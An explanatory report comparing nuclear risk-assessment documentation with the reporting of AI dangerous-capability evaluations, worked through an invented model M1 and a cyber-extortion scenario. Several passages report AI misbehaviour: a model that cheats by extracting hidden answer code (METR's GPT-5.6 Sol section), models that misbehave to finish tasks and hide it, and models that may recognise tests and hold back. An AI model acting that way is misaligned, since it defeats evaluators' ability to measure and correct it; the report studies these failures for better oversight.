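The calculation for scenario M1-S1 multiplies four figures, and somebody had to choose the data behind each one. Different choices could have given different figures, even with correct arithmetic. Nuclear analysts therefore have to record where each input comes from, and which data they discarded and why.

### The nuclear data requirement

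ASME's training material lists this duty as requirement DA-E2 of the standard's 2009 edition. The items appear in OpenPRA's *Documentation Demonstrating Regulatory Compliance in the Data Analysis Schema*, which comes from a software project that turns the standard's requirements into data fields and numbers this one DA-E1. The analysts record:

- the boundaries of each system and component
- the probability model for each basic event, such as the failure of one pump
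- the sources of generic figures, which come from the whole industry
- the sources of the plant's own data, and the periods they cover
- the justification for excluding any data
- the basis for estimating how often several components fail from the same cause
- the reason for each prior, the starting estimate that analysts update with the plant's data
- each resulting estimate, with its uncertainty.

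Component boundaries come first because they determine what counts as a failure. OpenPRA's example boundary for an emergency generator includes the engine, the generator, the starting system and the local control panel, so a control panel fault that prevents starting counts as a generator failure. Under a narrower boundary, the fault would belong to another component, and an analyst who mixed the two definitions could count it twice or not at all.

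Another of OpenPRA's examples leaves out generator data from before 2018 because engineers had made a major change to the starting system. That is a good reason in principle, but to check it, a reviewer would also need to know how many failures the analysts dropped with the old data.

### Combining the plant's own data with industry data

A single plant starts its emergency generators too rarely to give a reliable failure rate. For example, twenty successful starts in a row do not show that a generator never fails. EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, advises analysts to use as much of the plant's own history as possible, and to use well-founded industry information where that history is too limited (EPRI 2013).

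Idaho National Laboratory publishes industry averages for US plants. Its original analysis mostly used data from 1998–2002, and its third update mostly used data from 2006–2020. A record that cites "the industry average" without naming the edition could refer to data from either period.

Analysts usually combine the two kinds of data by Bayesian updating, which starts from the industry figure and adjusts it as plant data come in. Suppose the industry figure for the invented plant's generators is 1 failure in 100 starts, and the analyst gives it the same weight as 100 actual starts. The plant's own generators have failed twice in 50 starts. The combined estimate is:

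(1 + 2) / (100 + 50) = 0.02

The prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99. The estimate of 2% lies between the industry's 1% and the plant's 4%. If the analyst had given the industry figure the weight of 1,000 starts, with 10 failures, the estimate would have been about 1.1% (12/1,050), so the weight needs as much justification as the figure.

Excluding data can matter just as much. Suppose engineers redesigned the starting system after the first 20 starts, one of which had failed. The table shows three ways of treating those starts, with the industry figure again given a weight of 100.

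| Treatment of the plant's data | Failures in starts | Combined failure rate | Core-damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 2 in 50 | 2.0% | 0.0001 |
| Leave out all 20 starts before the redesign | 1 in 30 | 1.5% | 0.000077 |
| Leave out only the failure before the redesign | 1 in 49 | 1.3% | 0.000067 |

An operator required to stay below 0.0001 per year fails if all the data are used and passes with either exclusion. Leaving out the whole period is defensible, but leaving out only the failure is not, because the analyst would still be counting 19 successes by the old design. Readers can't tell from the final figure alone which exclusion the analyst made.

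### Expert judgement when data run out

Earthquake records are too short to show how often a very strong earthquake would strike near a particular nuclear plant, so seismic analysts depend heavily on expert judgement. The usual US procedure is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published it in 1997. It has four levels of increasing effort, and new studies for nuclear sites normally use one of the two highest.

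At those levels, the work is done in a series of workshops. Specialists first present the available data to a team of evaluators. Other experts then argue for their own models of where earthquakes occur and how the ground shakes, and the evaluators, who must be impartial, question them. The evaluators build a logic tree, whose branches are weighted alternative models, and test which branches affect the result most. A peer review panel attends throughout and can object while changes are still possible.

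The evaluators aren't trying to get everyone to agree on a single number. Their tree should cover the range of interpretations that a competent expert could defend, and the documentation has to give the reasons for each branch and its weight. Suppose one model puts the frequency of a damaging earthquake at 0.0001 per year and another at 0.0005, and the evaluators give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

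0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.00022 per year

The less favoured model accounts for about two-thirds of the total. If the evaluators had recorded only the majority's view, they would have reported less than half the frequency.

A 2012 SSHAC study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States also shows how to document the evidence behind such judgements. Some of its tables list the data the team considered, and others show how far the team relied on particular data in the final model. Readers can therefore tell whether the team gave a study little weight or missed it.

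AI developers also use expert panels. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which eight biosecurity specialists agree, over three rounds, on the test scores that should cause concern. A SSHAC record would also include the specialists' earlier positions and their reasons for changing them.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria. They cover the test's relevance to the threat, which version of the model was tested, how the developer built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what the model and the comparison group scored.

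| Subject | What the model report should state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How many there were, and how the developer chose them if it used only part of a test | Small sets give noisy scores, and a selection can be easier or harder than the full test |
| Format and scoring | Whether answers were multiple-choice or written, and any departure from the test designer's method | Multiple-choice options can help a model find the answer |
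| Answer key | Who wrote it, who checked it, and how they handled ambiguous questions | A faulty key marks good answers wrong |
| Human graders | Their number, expertise, recruitment and instructions, whether they were blinded, and how often they agreed | Unqualified or biased graders distort scores, and frequent disagreement suggests unclear questions |
| AI grader | The model, its instructions, the number of gradings per answer, and its agreement with experts | AI graders vary from run to run and can favour models from their own family |
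| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and how hard testers tried to get around them | Refusals can hide an ability that an attacker could still reach |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, fine-tuning, attempts per question and computing limits | A low score may reflect a weak effort by the testers |
| Scores | Usually the average and the maximum | A single dangerous answer can matter even if the average is harmless |
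| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure, and the number of runs | Small differences may be due to chance |
| Other conditions | Results with, for example, more tools or fewer safeguards | Readers can see what drives the score, and the developer can't report only the most convenient condition |
| Human baseline | Who took part, what they scored, and what time, resources and incentives they had | An unmotivated group makes the model look more dangerous than it is |
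| No human baseline | Why there is none, and what readers should compare the score with | A score of 60% means little by itself |

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. The information must appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline published only in the test designer's paper. This rule saves the reader from having to find out which version of the test the paper described.

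STREAM also has five criteria for interpreting the results. They cover what the developer concluded, which results would have changed that conclusion, how it expects performance to develop in the near future, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether staff disagreed. A developer gets full credit for the second criterion only if it states whether it registered its interpretation with a third party or in public before testing.

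The standard measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test honestly. It is also weaker than DA-E2 on exclusions. Its criteria cover ambiguous questions and the number of runs behind the reported statistics, but not runs that the developer started and then discarded. A developer that ran a benchmark 12 times and dropped two runs could report the other 10 and lose no points.

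### Three model reports compared with the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, written by three of STREAM's authors in October 2025, applies STREAM to model reports published before the standard existed. It covers the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authors chose these partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to compare.

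Two analysts scored most of the benchmarks independently, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed the scores, settled the few disagreements that remained by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. The totals include 23 criteria, not 28, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met partially or fully by at least one report, and eight were met fully by at least one. No report came close to meeting 16 for any single benchmark. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one with long written answers about biological risks. The Claude report met 11 of 23 for its best-documented benchmark, and the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any benchmark.

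The developers often left out different information. For a virology test, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two reports gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Each company could have filled some of its gaps by following a competitor's reporting practice.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better. Human scores would have changed that impression. When the study added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

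The version of that test mattered for o3 as well. OpenAI used questions with one correct option, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, so a reader of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

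None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, which include sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. Developers may worry that a sample question could help an attacker or end up in training data. According to the study, a developer can black out the sensitive parts, and publishing one question carries far less risk than publishing the whole test.

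These scores describe three reports from spring 2025, and by October of that year the authors already had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Guidance and tools have developed since. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. Reuel and colleagues' database is used to find missing information across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and an empty field counts as a claim the developer hasn't made. SecureBio publishes its own report beside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that readers see its findings in context, and it corrects errors publicly. None of these efforts repeats the STREAM scoring on newer model reports.

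### Planned and unplanned analyses

Researchers who analyze their data in enough ways will eventually find something that seems interesting. They can guard against this by registering their main analysis before the study and labeling any other analysis as unplanned. Hong and colleagues (2026) did so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS describes.

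The participants were novices. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. The planned primary outcome was completing the whole series of laboratory tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet group.

These numbers are too small to show much. Even if 10 people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on completing the series, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

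After the trial, the researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). The paper labels this estimate as post hoc, so readers know to treat it as a reason for another trial. Presenting it as the main result would have made the data look like a finding that AI helps novices, while leaving it out would have made the trial look more reassuring than it was.

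In their preliminary advice on uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues also say researchers should disclose how they chose the task. A safe study may have to use a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, and it may last days when a real attacker would have months.

Because the record gives the models' dates, readers can also see when the evidence is out of date. When M1 is released, as planned, in June 2026, the models in the trial will be about a year old. M1's developer can still learn from the trial how novices performed with only the internet, but not how much M1 would help them.

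### Failures that a good record exposes

A developer that reports only its most convenient result can mislead readers without stating anything false. In STREAM's invented examples, one model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with additional software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. The human experts average 62%, so the model looks either clearly weaker than the experts or about as good, depending on which score the developer publishes. McCaslin and colleagues compare this kind of risk to the case of Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years. A numbered, dated list of every evaluation the developer started makes it much harder to drop an unwelcome result, because a missing entry leaves a gap.

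Weak elicitation is hard to detect from the scores, so the record should show what the testers tried, how much time they spent, and why runs failed. If most failures occurred because the model misread the format of a tool's output, the testers should fix the tool and rerun the test before drawing any conclusion about the model.

Test questions can get into a model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorisation. The developer should record when each test became public and whether it searched the training data for the questions. As a further check, it can write new questions of similar difficulty. If the model scores 80% on the published questions and 55% on the new ones, memorisation is a likely explanation, though the new questions may be harder. This contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so in a dangerous-capability assessment it is a less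 dangerous error than weak elicitation. But it can hide real progress between two models if both have memorised the answers.

A model that recognises a test might hold back or behave unusually well. The developer can search the transcripts for mentions of being tested and report the results of those runs separately. A low count is only weak reassurance, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can also make the task more realistic and check whether the behaviour changes.

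Unexplained exclusions are the easiest failure to prevent. Before testing, the developer writes down its rule for excluding runs, and afterward it lists each run it excluded. Ideally, someone who doesn't know whether a run succeeded decides whether the rule applies to it.

### The data record for M1

M1's developer needs two sets of data, one for the scenario and one for the test. All the figures are invented. The scenario figures come from incident records for 2023–2025:

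| Figure in scenario M1-S1 | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts per year | 3,000 attempts in three years | Many victims never report a failed attempt |
| 10% gain entry | 300 of 3,000 attempts | Missing failures would make this figure too high |
| 5% spread to critical systems | 15 of 300 entries | Some attackers may have used AI without leaving evidence of it |
| 20% cause damage above the threshold | 3 of those 15 cases | One more or one fewer case would change it a lot |

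The developer left out attacks in which investigators had found signs of AI use, because the scenario needs a baseline without AI. This exclusion is reasonable, but it gives that baseline only if investigators noticed AI use whenever it occurred. The first two weaknesses partly cancel out. If there were actually 2,000 attempts a year and still 100 entries, the entry rate would be 5% and the rest of the calculation would stay the same.

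The test covers the one step the developer expects M1 to affect. M1 or a person started from one computer inside a test network and had to reach a server that stood in for a critical system.

| Field | M1 | People without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test | Checkpoint M1-c41, working by itself | 40 adults with ordinary computer skills and no security training |
| Resources | Code interpreter | Internet and publicly available software, but no AI |
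| Limit | 2 million tokens per run | 8 hours per person |
| Dates | 6–15 May 2026 | 22 April–1 May 2026 |
| Attempts started | 45 | 40 |
| Attempts excluded | 5 | 0 |
| Successes | 6 of 40 (15%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

The people's 5% success rate exactly matches the rate in the incident records, but with only two successes, the match is partly luck. The developer built the test network in April 2026, never published it, and found no trace of it in M1's training data.

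The record also explains the five exclusions:

| Run | What happened | Reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | The test network failed to start | M1 had nothing to attack |
| 17 | The log file was incomplete | Nobody could verify the result |
| 23 | The developer's servers went down | The run ended early |
| 38 | M1 reached the server with a password that the network's builders had left in a file by mistake | The builders had not intended this route |

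The first four exclusions follow a rule the developer wrote before testing, which covers equipment faults that prevent a run or its scoring. Run 38 doesn't fit that rule. The developer excluded it after seeing that M1 had succeeded, and real organisations also leave passwords in files, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for it to count. Including it would give 7 successes in 41 runs, or about 17%. Counting all five excluded runs as failures would give 13% (6 of 45), and counting them all as successes would give 24% (11 of 45).

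According to the transcripts, 11 of the 34 failed runs stopped at the token limit, so a larger budget might have produced more successes. In 9 of the 40 scored runs, M1 wrote that it might be in an exercise. It succeeded in 1 of those 9 and in 5 of the other 31, but there are too few runs to show whether suspecting an exercise made a difference.

The tests covered M1 working alone and people working without it, but not people using M1, as the scenario describes. To use the 15%, the developer has to assume that an extortion group with M1 would do about as well as M1 alone. The developer records this as a key assumption because a group might do better by correcting M1's mistakes, or worse by giving it poor instructions.

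## Stating quantitative conclusions and their uncertainty

M1 reached the server in 15% of its scored runs, compared with 5% for people without AI. The developer still has to turn those percentages into a conclusion about the extortion scenario and tell readers how much to trust it. Nuclear analysts do similar work under NRC guidance, which covers both the number and what must accompany it.

### What a nuclear result has to show

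The main figure is the core-damage frequency, which the NRC wants as a mean. For rare events the mean is often higher than the analysts' middle estimate, because the true frequency can't fall below zero but could be many times higher than they think. Suppose the analysts of the invented plant take 0.00005 per year as their middle estimate, with equal chances that the truth is above or below it. Under a lognormal distribution, a common choice in PRA, the mean depends on how far the uncertainty extends upwards:

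| The analysts are 95% sure that the true frequency is below | Mean frequency per year |
|---|---|
| 3 times the middle estimate | 0.00006 |
| 10 times the middle estimate | 0.00013 |

An operator with a limit of 0.0001 per year passes with the narrower uncertainty and fails with the wider one, even though the middle estimate is the same in both cases. Analysts who become less sure of a figure may therefore have to report a higher risk, even if nothing at the plant has changed.

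The NRC also expects analysts to identify what contributes most to the total, and it lists four standard measures for doing so. Suppose the plant's only other accident sequence is a pipe break that adds 0.00003 per year, for a total of 0.00008. For the failure of the emergency generators, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Meaning | Generator failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance | Share of the total from sequences that include this failure | 0.00005 / 0.00008 = 62.5% |
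| Risk achievement worth | How many times higher the total would be if the failure always happened | 0.00503 / 0.00008 ≈ 63 |
| Risk reduction worth | How many times lower the total would be if it never happened | 0.00008 / 0.00003 ≈ 2.7 |
| Birnbaum importance | Difference in the total between always and never | 0.005 per year |

The Fussell-Vesely figure shows where the risk is now. A maintenance manager might care more about the risk achievement worth, because it shows how much the plant depends on keeping the generators in good condition.

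Such rankings can mislead when analysts have studied some hazards more carefully than others. Fire may look like the plant's main problem only because nobody has refined a rough estimate that errs on the high side. The NRC therefore wants analysts to assess this kind of bias for each group of hazards before they add the groups' risks together.

Analysts also have to test their key assumptions, one at a time and in logical combinations. The invented plant's frequency rises to 0.0001 per year with the 2% generator failure rate and to 0.00015 with the more pessimistic model of human error. Both changes together give 0.0003, three times the limit. If an analyst reported only the separate tests, readers would think the plant was never far above the limit.

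For this calculation, the ASME/ANS standard (under the heading QU-F in the 2009 edition) requires analysts to document the total and its main contributors, how they combined the parts of the model, the results of the sensitivity studies, and any limitations that would affect later uses. They must also record the frequency below which their software drops an accident sequence. The NRC expects them to set this cut-off low enough that lowering it further would barely change the total.

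### The result for M1

With M1, the developer replaces the 5% chance of spreading to critical systems with the 15% from the test:

1,000 per year × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 events per year

The 15% figure comes from only six successes in 40 runs, and its exact 95% interval is 5.7% to 29.8%. Six or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time at a true rate of 5.7%, as would six or fewer at 29.8%. Putting these two rates into the calculation gives a range of 1.1 to 6.0 events per year, compared with the unaided figure of 1.

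The 15% figure is the observed share of successes, and a nuclear analyst would probably report a slightly higher mean. If every success rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely before the test, the mean afterwards would be 16.7% (7/42), or 3.3 events per year. The difference is small compared with the interval, so the developer keeps 3.0 and states that it used the observed share.

The range does not establish that M1 makes severe attacks more common, even though all of it lies above the unaided figure of 1.0, because the 1.0 comes from real incidents and the 1.1 from a test network. If M1 did even 15% worse on real networks than on the test network, the bottom of the range would fall below 1.0.

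The 40 people who attempted the same task are a fairer comparison. M1's success rate was three times theirs, but because only two of them succeeded, the ratio is very uncertain. Its approximate 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying 3 by the same factor:

e^(1.96 × √(1/6 − 1/40 + 1/2 − 1/40)) ≈ 4.7

The resulting interval is 0.6 to 14. Since it includes 1, the tests do not establish an increase. If M1 and the people had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 26% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The tests can't rule out a tenfold increase either, so reporting "no significant difference" without the interval would be misleading.

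More attempts would narrow the interval for the ratio. If 80 runs and 80 people produced the same percentages, it would be about 1.01 to 8.9, which just excludes 1. The developer would need another 40 people for up to eight hours each, a small burden compared with the consequences of a wrong release decision.

The range of 1.1 to 6.0 covers only the uncertainty from M1's 40 runs. The 20% of cases that cause damage above the threshold is also uncertain, because it rests on 3 cases out of 15 and has an exact interval of 4.3% to 48.1%. Varying it across that interval, with everything else fixed, would move the result between about 0.65 and 7.2 events per year. Combining the sampling uncertainty in all four figures gives a range of roughly 0.9 to 11. The developer should report the ratio of the estimates with and without M1 as well as the total, because the damage figure affects both estimates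 equally and cancels out of the ratio.

Sampling error is also only part of the problem. The developer assumes that success on the test network transfers fully to real networks, and nobody has measured that. It also assumes that M1 doesn't change the number of attempts. The table shows what happens when these and other choices change:

| Change | Chance of spreading to critical systems | Events per year |
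|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 3.0 |
| Include run 38, which used the forgotten password | 17% | 3.4 |
| Count all five excluded runs as failures | 13% | 2.7 |
| Count all five excluded runs as successes | 24% | 4.9 |
| Assume the 11 runs that hit the token limit would have succeeded | 42.5% | 8.5 |
| Halve the transfer to real networks | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Double the number of attempts | 15% | 6.0 |
| Halve the transfer and double the attempts | 7.5% | 3.0 |
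| Assume the token-limited runs would have succeeded and double the attempts | 42.5% | 17.0 |

The token limit affects the total a great deal, while the dispute over run 38 hardly changes it. The developer could resolve much of the uncertainty about the limit's effect by rerunning the 11 tasks with a higher limit.

The last combination is logical in the NRC's sense. If a larger budget made M1 much better at spreading through networks, extortion would become more profitable, and more groups would probably try it. Two of the changes also cancel exactly, leaving the total at the original 3.0, so a reviewer who agrees with the developer's total may still disagree with two of the assumptions behind it.

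### When every run fails

Developers often hope for a test with no successes at all. Suppose M1 had failed in all 50 runs of another test. The highest success rate compatible with that result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the rate at which 50 straight failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

In scenario M1-S1, a success rate of 5.8% would mean about 1.2 events per year, slightly more than the unaided figure. Fifty failures in a row therefore wouldn't show that M1 was worse at this step than an unskilled attacker. The developer would need 59 straight failures to bring the upper limit on that rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

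Whether a 5.8% success rate is reassuring depends on how many times an attacker can try. At that rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts undetected would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Reporting only that "the model failed the test" omits the number of runs, which readers need to calculate either figure.

The 5.8% is also meaningless if weak elicitation, such as a broken tool, caused the failures.

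### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

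The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

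None of the three treatments is right for every threat. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the concern is automated research, because a model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can do the programming. But if the concern is hacking, finding a way into hidden files is close to the ability being assessed, much like M1's use of the forgotten password.

METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests mostly on evidence other than the measurement METR set out to make. Readers would not have seen this if METR had reported only a headline figure of 11.3 hours.

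### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic summarizes its overall assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, in a few words. It called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". By April 2026, it considered the risk very low but higher than before, having seen models misbehave to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hide what they were doing.

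In its *System Card* of 24 July 2026, Anthropic based its conclusion about Claude Opus 5's risk on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the fuller verdict as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

Three weeks later Anthropic raised its estimate to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

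Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason to report a higher risk, as the invented plant's mean frequencies show. But readers can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic's middle estimate also rose, or how much the risk would have to rise before the company called it "moderate". The same change of wording could describe a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20.

Anthropic's August report divides the expected harm from misaligned models into terms and treats each term as a product of factors. However, it rates the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so readers can't multiply them to check the result. Several of the ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without detection. If that claim were wrong, those ratings would all be too low.

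In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the conclusion. It had significant objections to the rigour of the argument and to how Anthropic interpreted its results. METR could criticise the reasoning but could not recalculate the risk estimate, because Anthropic's conclusion did not include a figure.

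### Published models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to supply such figures in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models that resemble scenario M1-S1 but cover more of the attack. Each model calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

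To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to answer for one ransomware scenario, and nine took part. Participants gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. Because nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, the researchers also had a language model play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible ones.

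For the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the model's and the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two, the risk appeared to fall. The language model's rationale was that current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The unaided estimates had wide, lopsided ranges, which the language model often replaced with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This change alone lowered the mean, which explains part of the apparent fall in risk. The researchers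 could trace the result because they had kept the ranges and the reasons behind them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a similar network of linked probabilities. When new evidence arrives, such as a better test score, the software updates every estimate in the network. Where data are scarce, the method can give more weight to the estimates of more confident experts.

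Weighting estimates by confidence could give the most influence to experts whose confidence is unjustified. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as they should if they knew they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, which suggests that some were confident without good reason.

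### The dispute over numbers

Murray and colleagues themselves list many of the reasons to doubt these numbers. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often conceal attacks to protect their reputations. Different sources give widely different values for the same statistic, and data more than a year old may no longer describe how criminals work.

Correcting a wrong estimate from real incidents would also be slow. If M1 had no effect and severe attacks continued at an average of one a year, about 8% of years would still have three or more. If M1 tripled the average, about 20% of years would have one attack or none. Nuclear engineers can't wait for accidents to check their estimates of total risk either, but they can test pumps and generators thousands of times.

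Sceptics also point out that attackers, unlike failing equipment, adapt and look for weak points. Suppose attackers divide their efforts equally among three routes into a network, with success rates of 2%, 5% and 8%, for an average of 5%. If an AI model raises the success rate of the best route to 30%, an analyst who assumes the same division of effort gets an average of about 12%. Attackers who notice the change will all take the best route and succeed 30% of the time.

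The nuclear precedent is of little help with this, because the NRC's guide and the ASME standard both exclude sabotage from their analysis of human failures. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a capable AI system may itself find ways to cause harm that its designers did not anticipate.

The third complaint is false precision. A figure such as 3.0 looks more certain than the evidence justifies, and people tend to repeat it without its uncertainty interval. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

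They nevertheless published the numbers, because detailed estimates let experts see exactly where they disagree. A reviewer of M1 who doubts the figure of 1,000 attempts can replace it. If the reviewer were told only that the risk is "low", they couldn't tell how many attacks the developer assumed, or whether it had considered the question.

Defenders of numerical estimates are right that the record should include them. Scarce data and adaptive attackers make a verdict of "low" just as unreliable as an estimate of 3.0, and the word makes the weakness harder to see. The sceptics are more persuasive about the final decision. If reasonable assumptions move the result from 1.5 to 17 events per year, a rule that permits release only below 5 would mostly reward developers for choosing convenient assumptions.

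### Ranges, bounds and conditions for changing the conclusion

A developer can show that its estimates are imprecise by giving them as rough bands, which Wisakanto and colleagues favour. For M1, a band of 1 to 10 events per year would fairly describe the total, but it would hide the possible tripling that the assessment was supposed to investigate, because the estimates with and without M1 (3 and 1 events per year) both fall within it. The developer should therefore also report the ratio of the two estimates, with its interval.

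Bounds are most useful for the figures with the poorest data. If M1 always spread from the point of entry to critical systems, there would be 20 events per year (1,000 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.20). That is a ceiling as long as the other three figures hold. The developer would need to test M1's success rate further only if it couldn't accept 20 events per year. Nuclear operators also use bounds. The NRC's guide covers only PRA, but it refers operators to separate guidance on bounding analyses, which they can use to justify leaving something out of the model.

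The developer should also state what would change its conclusion. METR did something close to this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It gave a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk improvement with no risk-critical changes in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. A reader who later learns of such a change knows to revisit the judgement.

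Conditions can be hard to apply when the evidence is ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, but a developer that used it as a condition would have to say what evidence could distinguish a safer model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, because otherwise no result could count as reassuring.

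M1's conditions can be more specific:

| New evidence | Change to the conclusion |
|---|---|
| A larger comparison puts the whole interval for the ratio above 1 | The tests now establish an increase |
| People using M1 succeed in more than 30% of attempts | The estimate of 3 events per year is too low, and the developer recalculates it |
| M1's success rate on realistic networks is a third of its test rate or less | The best estimate no longer shows an increase |
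| Attempted attacks rise well above 1,000 a year | The assumption that M1 does not affect the number of attempts needs review |

The developer can get the first three kinds of evidence by running more tests, ideally before 9 June. Incident reports will arrive only after release, often months late, so the record should state who will check them and when.

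## Preparing the record for independent review

Employees of a company that wants to release M1 on 9 June wrote the model's record. Nuclear analysts also work for companies with a stake in the result, so the ASME/ANS standard requires other engineers to review their probabilistic risk assessments.

### Nuclear peer review, step by step

The NRC endorses the August 2019 revision of NEI 17-07, a guide to these reviews from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the US nuclear industry. Anderson (2018) of NEI sent the NRC an earlier draft that still has NRC staff comments in its margins. In several of them, staff complain that practice falls short of what the draft describes.

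The operator first assesses its own PRA against every requirement in the review's scope. For each requirement, it names the capability category it claims, explains why and cites the supporting documents. NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), a companion guide for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, tells operators not to request a review until they have finished this self-assessment. Otherwise the reviewers would spend much of their visit looking for files.

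The 2018 draft recommends five to eight reviewers for a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The team leader should have at least 10 years' experience in nuclear PRA, and each member should have worked on or managed at least one PRA of the kind under review. Reviewers should not judge work that they or their direct supervisor performed or supervised.

Beyond that, the team's independence is limited. The operator approves every member and can use staff from its company's other plants or contractors who do other work for it. The draft's justification is that complete independence is hard to combine with expertise. AI developers face the same difficulty, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them.

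The NRC notes that reviewers' qualifications have occasionally been questioned, even though industry guidance calls for including their CVs in the final report. According to one staff comment on the draft, the CVs were updated afterwards in the few such cases.

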